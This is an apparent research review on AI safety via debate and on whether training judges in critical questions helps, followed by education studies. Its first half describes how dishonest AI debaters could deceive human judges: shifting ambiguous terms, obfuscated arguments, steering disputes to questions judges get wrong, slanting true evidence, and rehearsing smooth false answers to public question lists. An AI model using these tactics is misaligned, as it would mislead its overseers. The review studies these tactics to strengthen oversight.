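A question helps the judge only if debaters who are right tend to answer it differently from debaters who are wrong. Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that a debater is right, and that debaters who are right can produce the expert's original report 90% of the time, against 50% for those who are wrong. The judge's confidence should rise to 64% if the debater produces the report and fall to 17% if not. Asking whether the expert is a professor would not change the judge's confidence if both kinds of debater would always cite a professor. The traditional lists do not rank questions by how well they separate the two kinds of debater, and the ranking would change as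 debaters learned to prepare for the questions.

### Questions put harder to one side

Distrust can change a judge's verdict only if the judge distrusts one debater more than the other. Suppose a judge rates one case at seven out of ten and the other at five. If the judge deducts two points from each out of suspicion, the stronger case still wins, but if the judge deducts three points from the stronger case alone, it loses.

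Critical questions can produce the same bias without the judge noticing. Suppose that in a short debate even a sound argument leaves one in four questions unanswered. A judge who asks one debater eight questions and the other four should expect the first to leave two unanswered and the second to leave one. If the judge simply counts unanswered questions, the debater who was asked more will look worse, regardless of who is right.

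Judges may well question the two sides unevenly. Belief bias would lead them to question more closely the conclusion they dislike. A debater who builds a detailed case also gives them more to question than one who only attacks. Barnes and colleagues were concerned about this imbalance after seeing honest debaters do worse when they spent the debate attacking a dishonest opponent's account of the problem. They later required both sides to present their own cases at the same time and then object to each other's.

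A judge could follow the same principle by asking the same questions about the same type of argument on both sides. If both debaters cite experts, both should show what their experts wrote. The judge need not penalize both debaters equally, because one expert may turn out not to have said what the debater claimed.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

To stop debaters from evading questions, Barnes and colleagues made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before, until the dispute was narrow enough to judge. This exposed another tactic, in which a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous phrase and choose its meaning only after seeing which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

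One of their problems concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air:

- If it means the ice alone, the displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill over.
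- If it means the ice and the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase.

The debater means the ice alone when the opponent denies that displacement increases, but the ice and air together when the opponent denies that the water would spill. Each reply is reasonable by itself, and the opponent had only 250 characters to explain the trick to a judge who was new to the physics.

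Asking "What do you mean by the iceberg?" helps only if the debater has to answer before knowing what the opponent will attack. Barnes and colleagues achieved this with a form of cross-examination. In the version for AI debaters, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot fit its answer to the attack. The opponent then attacks the step from displacement to spilling if the answer is "the ice alone", or the claim that displacement increases if the answer is "ice and air". If copies give different answers or refuse to answer, the opponent shows the judge their responses.

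An experiment with images suggests how much commitment matters. Irving and colleagues trained a classifier, acting as judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 89% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, accuracy fell to 74%.

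Human debaters can't be saved and copied, so Barnes and colleagues approximated saved copies by returning to the earlier round and replaying the debate whenever an answer seemed to have changed to suit the situation. They found cross-examination promising, but warned that combining evasion with inconsistency might still defeat it. AISI points out that more recent experiments with people, such as Michael and colleagues', have not used cross-examination, and asks researchers to test whether its benefits can be replicated.

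A judge can get part of the benefit with less effort by asking what the key terms mean right after the opening statements. This should work for a phrase with two meanings, but it will not work for a concept that takes more text to define than the judge has time to read. Barnes and colleagues expect ambiguity to do the most harm in such cases.

### Arguments too long to question

Cross-examination does not help when neither debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that debaters could often win with "obfuscated arguments". Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is so long that neither can find the mistake. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

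If one step of a 1,000-step argument is false and the opponent has time to question 20, the chance of reaching the false one is 2%. The opponent also can't find it by repeatedly halving the argument, as in the example of counting primes, because that requires knowing which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A standard test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it, and is therefore prime. One of the two claims must be false, but anyone who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors.

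Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could probably learn to distrust that argument. Their physics debates worried them more, because they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. To build one, the debater chooses a relevant claim that would be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

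Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the physics problems, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. When the debaters disagreed about a single claim, the widest gap was roughly 100% confidence versus 96%, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that some arguments get this long because reasoning that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge.

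Questioning individual steps therefore gives the judge almost no information, because every step of the honest argument survives and so does nearly every step of the dishonest one. A judge who rejected both out of general distrust would let a dishonest debater defeat any long, sound argument by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere.

One of Walton's critical questions does apply to the argument as a whole. In the original proposal, as Michael and colleagues describe it, a debater's failure to refute an argument could serve as reliable proof of it. This is an argument from lack of evidence, and the critical question for such arguments is how thorough the search has been. A judge who learns that the debaters have checked 20 of the argument's 1,000 steps should not treat it as proved, but still can't tell from this which side is right.

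### Making fragile arguments lose

Later protocols deal with obfuscation by changing who has to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, states how probable each one is. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can locate an error, Bob wins.

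Their example is a large change to a computer program. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to find the bug, but here he can say that several parts probably don't work, and Alice has to respond with evidence, such as reliable tests. If she has written code whose faults neither of them can find, she cannot show that any of Bob's low estimates is unreasonable. In effect, the burden of proof stays with the side that made the long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has.

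The drawback is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument, if its conclusion is too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of its steps. Suppose a conclusion needs all 1,000 of its steps to be true. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. Yet Alice would find it very hard to show that 99.9% should have been 100%. To be sure of winning, she needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one that small changes in these probabilities would not overturn. They found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of their main theorem defined stability, and now describe the protocol as mitigating the problem.

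*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either challenges one of Alice's smaller claims or objects that her argument is too sensitive to errors. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, the true number is at most 49, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random gives Bob about a one in four chance of exposing her, and ten checks would succeed about 95% of the time. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under this protocol, he can instead object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and Alice loses.

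Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can handle such problems with substantially fewer checks if it uses human judgments only as answers, without any information about how people reach them.

These protocols suggest asking how many of an argument's claims would have to be wrong before its conclusion failed, a question missing from the lists for individual schemes. A judge could ask this without understanding the subject deeply, but a dishonest debater may lie about the answer, so the judge would need the opponent to check it. It is uncertain how people would cope with either protocol, and AISI lists a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants among its open problems.

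### A judge who is wrong 2% of the time

Even a perfect protocol ends with a person answering a question, and that person may be wrong. Geoffrey Irving described a model of this problem in a 2025 post for UK AISI. In his model, the judge answers at most a fraction ε of questions incorrectly, and nobody knows which ones.

The difficulty is that ε depends on where the questions come from. A judge might be wrong about 2% of the questions that people ordinarily face, but trained debaters do not choose questions at random. If they steer half of all disputes to the questions that the judge gets wrong, and the rest are ordinary, the share of wrong verdicts is:

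0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 2% = 51%

The judge's ability has not changed, but the verdicts are now slightly worse than coin tosses.

The digit experiment shows such steering on a small scale. When Irving and colleagues revealed pixels at random, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. After debates, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and debaters found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because debaters were allowed to reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

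Irving proposes letting Bob choose a small set of questions, no more than the fraction ε, and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up despite that many errors. The rule still requires agreement on which collection of questions to use when measuring ε. A low error rate on questions from ordinary life guarantees little if debates produce very different ones.

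Readers of the post raised two further objections. One reader asked how to measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. The reply was that researchers could give some questions to teams of experts with more time and compare the results. Another reader pointed out that the small set Bob controls might contain everything relevant to a narrow question, in which case Alice couldn't prove even a true answer.

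### Removing errors or moving them

Suppose judges learn a list of critical questions and halve their error rate on ordinary questions, from 2% to 1%. If debaters can still steer half of all disputes to questions the judges get wrong, the share of wrong verdicts falls only from 51% to 50.5%. If the list also made those questions harder to find, so that debaters could steer only a tenth of disputes to them, the share would fall to about 11%. An experiment with untrained debaters could detect the lower error rate but not show which of these results would follow.

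There is reason to expect that using critical questions would shift some errors to forms the questions don't catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training AI systems to win human approval concentrates their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. If every judge used the same public list, debaters would learn to prepare an answer to every question on it. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed method for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, bases part of a score on the share of applicable critical questions that have answers. If a debater's reward depended on that share alone, the debater could increase it with complete but false answers. *TRACE* uses the questions for screening and leaves the final assessment to more formal tests.

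Keeping the list secret would not help for long, since debaters learn from verdicts and could discover which replies satisfy judges without seeing the questions. Diverse juries might help more. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that they could reduce judge hacking. If jurors make different mistakes, a debater has to find a falsehood that deceives most of them. Giving every juror the same list could weaken this protection by making their mistakes more alike.

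Whether a question removes an error depends mainly on how easily someone can check the answer. If software marks verbatim quotations, as in Michael and colleagues' debates, a debater who has misreported an expert cannot produce a marked quotation that supports the claim. Asking for one makes the lie harder, even for a well-prepared debater. A question about how a researcher chose her sites has no such check unless the opponent can consult the study. Without a check, a debater can learn to answer smoothly, and the judge may become more confident in a bad argument.

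### From hasty generalisation to presentation

Critical questions work best when the fault is a missing assumption that the judge can recognise and somebody can check. Several familiar fallacies fit this description. Liu and colleagues measured how such fallacies affect verdicts, but that does not establish whether critical questions would reduce the effect.

Selective evidence is harder for critical questions to detect because every statement may be true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that even when statements are accurate and the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a debater slants each report too slightly to affect who wins, but over many rounds the transcript conveys more and more about a matter the judge never asked about. For example,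 a debater could argue correctly for speed cameras while leaving the judge with a good opinion of one manufacturer. As a partial remedy, they propose looking for a persistent slant across several rounds. Critical questions would miss such a slant because they usually examine one argument at a time.

Barnes and colleagues met a similar problem when dishonest debaters divided a question in a misleading way and then made only true claims about the parts. Their later rules let the opponent challenge whether the claims together supported the answer. A judge can ask that too, but may need the opponent to propose a better division.

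| Tactic | Can critical questions reach it? | A question to ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty generalisation | Yes | How many cases are there, and are they typical? | The judge can see that a speech offers only one or two cases without knowing the subject |
| Post hoc reasoning | Yes | What else could have caused this? | Everyday knowledge often suggests another cause, and the opponent has a reason to name one |
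| Weak authority | Yes | Is this the expert's field, and what did the expert write? | The common failures each have a question, and quotations can settle some of them |
| Straw man | Partly | Where did your opponent say that? | The judge can compare the transcript, but may need to know the subject to notice a subtle distortion |
| False dilemma | Partly | Are there other options? | The question prompts a search, but a judge new to the subject may not know of a third option |
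| Begging the question | Partly | Would someone who doubts the conclusion accept this premise? | The judge can spot a conclusion repeated in similar words, but not one hidden in technical language |
| Ambiguous wording | Partly | Which meaning do you intend throughout? | The debater must answer before learning which step the opponent will attack |
| Obfuscated argument | Mostly not | How much of this has anyone checked? | The answer shows that the judge should be unsure, but not whether there is a flaw |
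| Selective evidence | Mostly not | What have you left out? | The debater who made the selection also answers the question, so the judge depends on the opponent or an outside source |
| Persuasive presentation | Mostly not | Would this convince me in half as many words? | There may be no faulty premise to question, and judges may not notice how style affects them |

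## Classroom studies of teaching critical questions

Most of the evidence on whether people can learn critical questions comes from schools and universities, where teachers use them mainly to improve students' essays. In *Douglas Walton's Contributions in Education*, Rapanta (2022) found 17 studies since 2011 that applied Walton's schemes in education. Rapanta concludes that researchers have often used critical questions to help students write about both sides of an issue, and that the use of the questions in classroom discussion needs more study.

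A student revising an essay knows what it is supposed to say, can repair its weak points, and is trying to persuade someone, whereas a debate judge has to decide whether to believe someone else's argument. Teaching critical questions could therefore improve students' essays without making the students harder to fool.

Students rarely address critical questions unprompted. Rapanta describes a 2009 study by Ralph Ferretti and colleagues in which children wrote about whether teachers should set more homework. Nearly all argued from consequences, but they mostly did not address the critical questions for that scheme.

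### Revising an essay

*Teaching critical questions about argumentation through the revising process* (Song and Ferretti, 2013) compared three groups of college students. One group learned to revise essays by asking and answering critical questions about two argument schemes, argument from consequences and argument from example. A second group learned to use the same schemes to develop their own case, without the critical questions. The third group had no instruction.

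The students who learned the critical questions wrote better essays than the other two groups, with more counterarguments, opposing positions and rebuttals. The students who learned only the schemes gave more reasons for their own side. These differences also appeared in first drafts, so students were applying what they had learned before they revised.

Two of the groups knew the schemes, so the extra attention to opposing views probably came from the questions. A judge who learned to recognise schemes but not to question them might only get better at defending what they already believed.

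Fan (2019), in *The Effects of Critical Questions on Undergraduate Students’ Argumentative Writing*, tried much briefer teaching. In the main comparison, 84 undergraduates wrote an essay about whether schools should hold students accountable for their behaviour on Facebook. They revised it on another day, and on a third day wrote about mobile phones in schools. Fan matched the students on their first essays and divided them into four groups of 21:

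- One group heard only that they should make the essay more convincing.
- One group had a 12-minute presentation on critical questions for arguments from consequences and from example.
- One group had an 8-minute presentation on what an essay should contain, including three reasons, the opposing opinion and a reply to it.
- One group had both presentations, which took 18 minutes.

Students kept their handouts for the final essay. The table shows average quality on a seven-point scale, and the average number of rebuttals in the final essay.

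| Group | First essay | Revised essay | Essay on new topic | Rebuttals, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction | 3.52 | 4.14 | 4.24 | 0.38 |
| Critical questions | 3.76 | 5.00 | 4.62 | 1.10 |
| List of contents | 3.67 | 5.24 | 4.95 | 2.48 |
| Both | 3.62 | 5.33 | 5.19 | 2.43 |

All three groups that had a presentation revised their essays better than the group with only the general instruction. On the new topic, only the students who had both presentations wrote significantly better essays than the general-instruction group. Students who had only the critical questions wrote more rebuttals than those with the general instruction, but with so few students the difference could be due to chance. Fan suggests the result was weak because the questions did not tell students to include rebuttals and nobody showed them how to turn a question into one.

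Telling students what to write therefore worked at least as well as giving them critical questions, and took less time. Fan's measure of quality may partly explain this. Raters estimated how likely an essay was to change a reader's mind, and considered whether it replied to opposing views and had a conclusion. The number of such elements and the student's typing speed together accounted for 60% of the variation in scores.

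Critical questions thus helped students write more persuasively, which is a debater's skill. Fan did not test whether the students became harder to persuade. A debater trained on the same questions might also become more persuasive, whichever side it defended.

### Questions in class discussions

Michael Nussbaum, an educational psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has combined critical questions with a V-shaped diagram. Students write arguments for each side along the two arms and a conclusion that weighs them at the bottom. Fan describes a 2011 study by Nussbaum and Ordene Edwards in which three middle-school classes used the diagram to discuss eight controversies in the news. Two of the classes also learned critical questions, and their diagrams contained more arguments that took account of several points of view. This advantage did not appear consistently when students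 later dealt with two new controversies without the discussion or the questions.

*Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (Nussbaum, Dove and colleagues, 2018) compared three sections of an undergraduate seminar. Students filled in diagrams before and during discussions of issues such as drug legalisation. In two sections, the diagram included a box of critical questions about arguments from consequences. Over time, students in those sections wrote more refutations related to the questions than students in the third.

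Students who had used the box also wrote more refutations in an in-class essay without it. In a course paper on whistleblowing, they mentioned moral principles more often but did not write more refutations, possibly because the questions they had practised were less useful for a topic that involves duty and loyalty as well as consequences.

Only one section served as a comparison, so a difference between the classes could have produced some of these results. The measure also favoured the students with the box, since it counted the kind of refutation the box prompted them to write. A count of refutations does not show how many were right.

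Wissinger (2012), in *Using Argumentative Discussions to Enhance the Written Arguments of Middle School Students*, made a fairer comparison, because pupils in both conditions had questions to discuss. Wissinger randomly assigned 151 pupils to the two conditions and taught them in small groups for three weeks on three historical controversies. Twelve groups learned the schemes for expert opinion and consequences, with their critical questions. The other twelve read the same documents and had comparable lessons in essay writing, but used traditional discussion questions.

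The pupils who used critical questions learned more history. They also scored higher for historical thinking, which covered using evidence and context, writing from an author's perspective, and rebuttals. Their essays were not longer or better overall, and they did no better on a reading comprehension test. All the pupils discussed questions, so the type of question probably made the difference. The history scores suggest that critical questions can help people learn unfamiliar material, which would be useful to a judge. However, these pupils had weeks to study each subject and its documents with a teacher.

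In these studies, the researchers chose one or two schemes in advance and gave students the matching questions. A debate judge would not know which types of argument to expect. *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions* (Nussbaum, Dove and Putney, 2023) recommends teaching a short list of questions for arguments of any type instead of questions specific to each scheme, partly because there are so many schemes (96 in one catalogue).

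Nussbaum, Van Winkle and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Science Instruction beyond the CER*, tried a list of critical questions with six middle-school science teachers. CER stands for claim, evidence and reasoning, the three parts that many science pupils learn to include in an argument. The teachers designed lessons that added the questions, and surveys at the start and end of the school year suggested that pupils had become more confident about criticising arguments.

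Only four of the six teachers were confident and skilled enough to use the questions in their lessons. Those four tended to find that the questions helped structure criticism and prompted deeper thinking. The pupils' confidence is weak evidence of ability, and it could have risen over a school year for other reasons. Debate judges might have the same difficulty as the other two teachers, because they would probably get much less preparation.

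People may also learn to question arguments by watching someone else do it. Rapanta discusses a 2015 study by Fabrizio Macagno and colleagues that includes a dialogue between a middle-school pupil and an adult trained in argument, about whether schools should expel disruptive students. The adult challenged the pupil's reasoning, drawing on several schemes, and the pupil gradually began to use similar challenges. Judges might similarly learn from a good debater, though they could also pick up unfair objections from a bad one.

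### Finding flaws in someone else's argument

In *Exploring the Effect of a Scaffolding Design on Students’ Argument Critique Skills*, Song, Chao and Attali (2020) asked pupils to find the faults in a letter to a newspaper, a task much closer to judging. In earlier research by Song and two other colleagues, eighth graders (mostly aged 13 or 14) read a letter that opposed a ban on advertising to children and contained several common fallacies. 83% of the pupils did not write a critique that identified the main problems and explained them clearly. Some missed the fallacies. Others had trouble explaining what was wrong, or did not connect their criticism to any particular part of the letter.

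For the 2020 trial, Song and colleagues recruited 472 seventh and eighth graders from three schools in two American states and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group went straight to writing a critique. The other two groups first answered seven multiple-choice questions. Five of these questions presented a flawed argument and asked which option explained the error, and the remaining two were about choosing words for a critique. One of the two groups that answered the questions also saw the correct answers, without explanations.

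Each pupil then critiqued a second letter on another topic, with no further preparation. The two topics were the advertising ban and a plan to pay pupils for good grades. The researchers randomised which came first. At least eight people scored each critique from 0 to 4. The table gives the average scores.

| Letter | No preparation | Seven questions | Seven questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
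| Advertising, critiqued first | 1.38 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| Payment for grades, critiqued first | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Payment for grades, critiqued second | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Advertising, critiqued second | 1.44 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

The preparation produced a clear gain only on the advertising letter, and only for pupils who critiqued it immediately afterwards. Seeing the correct answers did not increase the gain. For pupils who did not see them, the gain was 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, which is not the same as d′). Their average score of 2.00 was still "limited" under the scoring guide, a category that includes critiques that find one major problem but explain it poorly.

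The benefit did not last until the second letter, which pupils critiqued in the same class period. The preparation was very short, and most pupils found it difficult. Their average scores on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 2.8 to 3.4 out of 7, so many may not have learned the errors they were supposed to look for.

Song and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the topics. The advertising letter contained a mix of fallacies, as the multiple-choice questions did, while the letter about grades relied mainly on post hoc reasoning. To criticise that letter well, pupils had to think of other things that might have improved the grades. Many pupils also liked the idea of payment, which may have made them less willing to question the arguments for it.

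The preparation taught pupils to identify fallacies, and Song and colleagues recommend that future work teach critical questions. Pupils in this trial could not have earned a high score by rejecting everything, because they had to explain what was wrong. But both letters were deliberately flawed, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the pupils who became better critics would also have found fault with a good argument. A study of critical questions should therefore include some sound letters too.

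### Whole courses in argument

In 1994 Sanders, Wiseman and Gass published a study of 299 university students taking courses in argumentation and 58 taking a course in interpersonal communication. The students completed questionnaires in the first and last weeks of term. The argumentation students became better at recognising weak arguments from example and weak arguments about causes. They also felt more effective in arguments and became less verbally aggressive.

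Hasty generalisation and false cause are common faults in debates, so recognising them is a useful skill for a judge. However, Sanders and colleagues mention no similar gain in recognising strong arguments. Students who had only become more suspicious would also have rated more weak arguments as weak. Since the students had enrolled in different courses, those in the argumentation course may also have been more interested in improving.

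Quintana and Schunn (2019), in *Who Benefits From a Foundational Logic Course?*, looked for effects well beyond the course itself. They used the records of almost 15,000 University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, most of whom planned careers in science or health, to compare grade changes among 588 students who passed an introductory logic course with those among students who never took it.

After the course, students' average grade in their other subjects was about 0.07 points higher than expected on a four-point scale, where a B and a B+ differ by about 0.25 points. The gain was 0.13 for the quarter of students with the weakest academic records. Students who took the course in their second, third or fourth semester gained about 0.3 points, while those who took it later showed no reliable gain. When Quintana and Schunn adjusted for students choosing easier or harder courses, the overall estimate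 rose to between 0.13 and 0.14.

They suggest that logic courses improve skill in argument, which helps students in other subjects, but they measured only grades. Their method removes stable differences between students, but it cannot rule out that some students signed up for logic when they had begun to work harder in everything.

The strongest gains in reasoning come from argument mapping, in which students diagram how an argument's premises support its conclusion. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week undergraduate seminar in which students met weekly to map arguments from philosophy papers, completed problem sets and received individual feedback. The researchers tested the students with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which ask about the assumptions and flaws in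 short passages.

The seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group. If improvements followed a bell curve, the average seminar student improved more than about three quarters of the controls. The LSAT measures the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones better than a count of criticisms does, because each question has one correct answer and general suspicion does not help students find it.

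Cullen and colleagues did not assign students to the seminar at random, so those who took it may have been more motivated. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, reanalysed the data with several methods that compare seminar students with similar students in the control group, and they also concluded that the seminar had raised LSAT scores. These methods can adjust only for measured differences, and motivation is hard to measure.

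The importance of motivation is clearer in *Evaluating an intelligent tutoring system for making legal arguments*. The system, LARGO, helps law students diagram arguments made before the US Supreme Court and gives them feedback. A pilot study with volunteers supported the idea that students learn more from LARGO than from a text-based alternative, and students of lower aptitude benefited especially. When LARGO became compulsory in a university course, the two methods produced no difference in learning.

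How teachers introduce diagrams also seems to matter. Fairleigh Dickinson University reported in 2026 that students in a study by its researchers improved most when they used argument diagrams with focused, step-by-step instruction, and less when they used the diagrams throughout a course.

### From the classroom to a debate

The amount of teaching ranged from a few minutes to a whole term. The 12-week mapping seminar had a large effect, and the shortest lessons had little effect on new topics. But the researchers taught different skills and measured different outcomes, so the comparison cannot show how many hours of practice with critical questions a judge would need. Quintana and Schunn cite several reviews as evidence that students improve more when teachers explain the principles of critical thinking directly than when they expect students to pick them up while studying another subject.

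Unlike students taking a test, judges can keep the list of questions in front of them. Forgetting the questions may partly explain why Nussbaum and colleagues found no gain in refutations in the course paper. But the students in Fan's study still had their handouts when they wrote about phones, and those who had learned only the critical questions did not write significantly better essays than students with no questions. Judges would probably also need practice in turning a general question into a specific objection.

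A larger difference is that students in these studies wrote arguments, whereas a debate judge evaluates them. The studies show that people can learn critical questions and use them to improve their own arguments. None of the researchers measured whether students who had learned the questions accepted fewer false conclusions from a skilled opponent. Unlike an essay or a letter to a newspaper, a debater can also respond to critical questions.

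How well people question an argument also depends on what they know about its subject. Rapanta describes a 2012 study in which Susan De La Paz and colleagues analysed secondary students' essays on two historical topics. Six ways of arguing were related to the students' ability, but only one of them, argument from expert opinion, applied to both topics. A student who has learned to question one kind of argument may therefore need to question a different kind on the next topic.

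LSAT questions don't have this problem because each passage contains everything needed to answer them. Judges in AI debates often lack the information needed to answer critical questions, so even a judge trained to ask them would often need the opponent's help to answer them.

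## Laboratory studies of training people to spot persuasive but invalid arguments

How much a list of critical questions can add to a judge's own thinking depends partly on which questions people already ask. Researchers in the Netherlands have studied which questions people with no training in argument ask.

### What people ask without training

Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) interviewed 108 people for *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*. Each participant imagined applying for a job as a government minister's speechwriter. They had to think of a strong and a weak argument of one type, or scheme, rank several ready-made arguments of the same scheme, and explain their choices. The study covered five schemes, with 20 to 24 people for each.

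One of the ready-made arguments cited three famous footballers in support of nuclear energy. A participant who had not heard of Walton raised his field question by objecting that the three were known for football, and that the speaker should have said if they were also specialists in nuclear energy.

Šorm (2010), in *The good, the bad and the persuasive*, describes the interviews about expert opinion more fully. The table matches her counts to Walton's six questions.

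| Critical question | Participants who raised the point (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Expertise: is this person a real expert? | 24 |
| Trustworthiness: is the expert honest and unbiased? | 22 |
| Field: does the expertise cover this subject? | 15 |
| Backup evidence: can the expert support the opinion? | 14 |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | 2 |
| Opinion: what did the expert actually say? | 0 |

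Everybody thought about the expert's credentials, but hardly anybody asked about other experts, and nobody asked whether the speaker had reported the opinion accurately. Only the last two questions weakened the appeal to Professor Marsh in the invented speech about speed cameras.

Šorm points out that participants had little reason to suspect a misquotation, since her materials contained no transcripts or direct quotations to compare. The zero is therefore weak evidence that people never think of the question. But a judge also has no obvious reason to suspect a debater who misreports an expert, so prompting the judge to ask the question could be useful.

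Participants also used standards that are not on Walton's list. Thirteen of the 24 considered whether an opinion was out of date, for example when an argument relied on what the physicist Robert Oppenheimer said in the 1950s. Sixteen paid attention to careful wording, and some trusted a professor more because he said only that nuclear energy could help "under certain circumstances". Three preferred an expert who sounded certain. An AI debater could easily exploit a preference for careful wording by adding qualifications to its claims.

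People could also draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. One argument cited a nuclear physicist who had held the same opinion for years. One participant took this as a sign of reliability, while another thought he was defending his job at a nuclear power plant. A list of questions would have led both participants to consider his trustworthiness, but it would not have settled how much his long-held opinion should count.

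The interviews about other schemes showed similar gaps. All 22 people who judged arguments from consequences considered whether the promised result was desirable, and 20 considered whether the proposal would achieve it. Only seven asked whether there was a more efficient way, and six mentioned costs or disadvantages. Of the 20 who judged arguments from example, nine considered the number of examples and three whether they were typical. For arguments from cause to effect, 19 of 20 asked whether the cause was enough to produce the effect.

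People seem to question what an argument contains more readily than what it leaves out. They examine the expert, example or promised benefit it mentions, but rarely ask about other experts, atypical cases or drawbacks. If so, a short list of questions for debate judges could omit the ones nearly everyone already asks and focus on the ones people rarely ask.

Schellens and colleagues had to infer most of these standards from informal remarks, classifying "he doesn't have a clue", for example, as a comment about expertise. Participants also did not have to name every standard they knew, so the counts are a rough guide to what comes to mind. Participants compared several arguments side by side, which made differences easier to notice, so a judge reading a single speech might think of fewer questions.

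An earlier written test by the argumentation theorist Bart Garssen, which Schellens and colleagues describe, had much less encouraging results. Secondary school pupils wrote critical comments on arguments, and the share of comments that matched a critical question for the scheme was 31.7% for analogies, 11.0% for causal arguments, and 5.9% for a broad class that includes appeals to experts and examples. The pupils were younger than most of the interviewees and had no interviewer to prompt them.

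### Recognising a weakness and acting on it

People can sometimes tell a bad argument from a good one without being able to say why. In more than twenty experiments that Schellens and colleagues summarise, Frans van Eemeren and his co-workers showed people short conversations in which one speaker made either a fallacious move or a reasonable one. Participants almost always rated the fallacious moves as less reasonable. But when the researchers asked 15- to 17-year-olds to explain their ratings, most could not answer.

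Conversely, people can know a standard but fail to apply it. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, asked 235 untrained people how far they accepted 30 claims, each supported by an argument from analogy, authority or consequences. The researchers altered some arguments to violate a standard for their argument scheme. Participants responded to most of these violations, but not all. Hoeken, Šorm and Schellens (2014), in *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences*, ran a similar experiment with 196 people, using claims about whether an action would lead to a particular outcome.

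According to Schellens and colleagues' summary of this research, people were less likely to accept a claim when the source was untrustworthy, the examples were too few or irrelevant, or the cause was insufficient to produce the effect. Because the experiments compared stronger and weaker arguments, these results are evidence that people can distinguish between them.

All of Šorm's interviewees mentioned expertise, but in the experiments a lack of expertise did not always make people less likely to accept a claim. Schellens and colleagues suggest that the difference in expertise may have been too subtle. A footballer's views on nuclear energy are easy to dismiss, but a debater would more likely cite a scientist from a neighbouring field. Judges may need more help recognising a bad answer to the field question than remembering to ask it.

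### Half an hour of fallacy lessons

In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, Hruschka and Appel (2023) tested something close to a course in critical questions. They based a 30-minute online lesson on Walton's approach to schemes. It taught five fallacies: the straw man, begging the question, false cause, the slippery slope, and the complex question, which assumes something the other person has not accepted. For each fallacy, the lesson gave a worked example and two or three questions for deciding whether an argument was fallacious.

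The 116 participants were German undergraduates. Half took this lesson on fallacies, and the other half took a lesson of similar length on why people create fake news and how to recognise it. The fallacy lesson began with five fallacious arguments, and only three of the 58 students taking it marked all five as fallacious before the teaching started.

Both groups took the same tests seven to ten days later. The first test contained 12 fallacious arguments, and students had to say whether each was fallacious and explain what was wrong with it. Those who had learned about fallacies scored 1.07 standard deviations higher, a large effect for half an hour of teaching. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in that group did better than about 86% of the other group.

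The test also included three sound arguments, but Hruschka and Appel used them only as unscored filler. A student who called everything fallacious could therefore have earned full marks for identification. The explanations make it unlikely that suspicion alone produced the gain, since a student had to understand a fallacy to explain it. But the scores do not show whether the lesson also led students to reject sound arguments.

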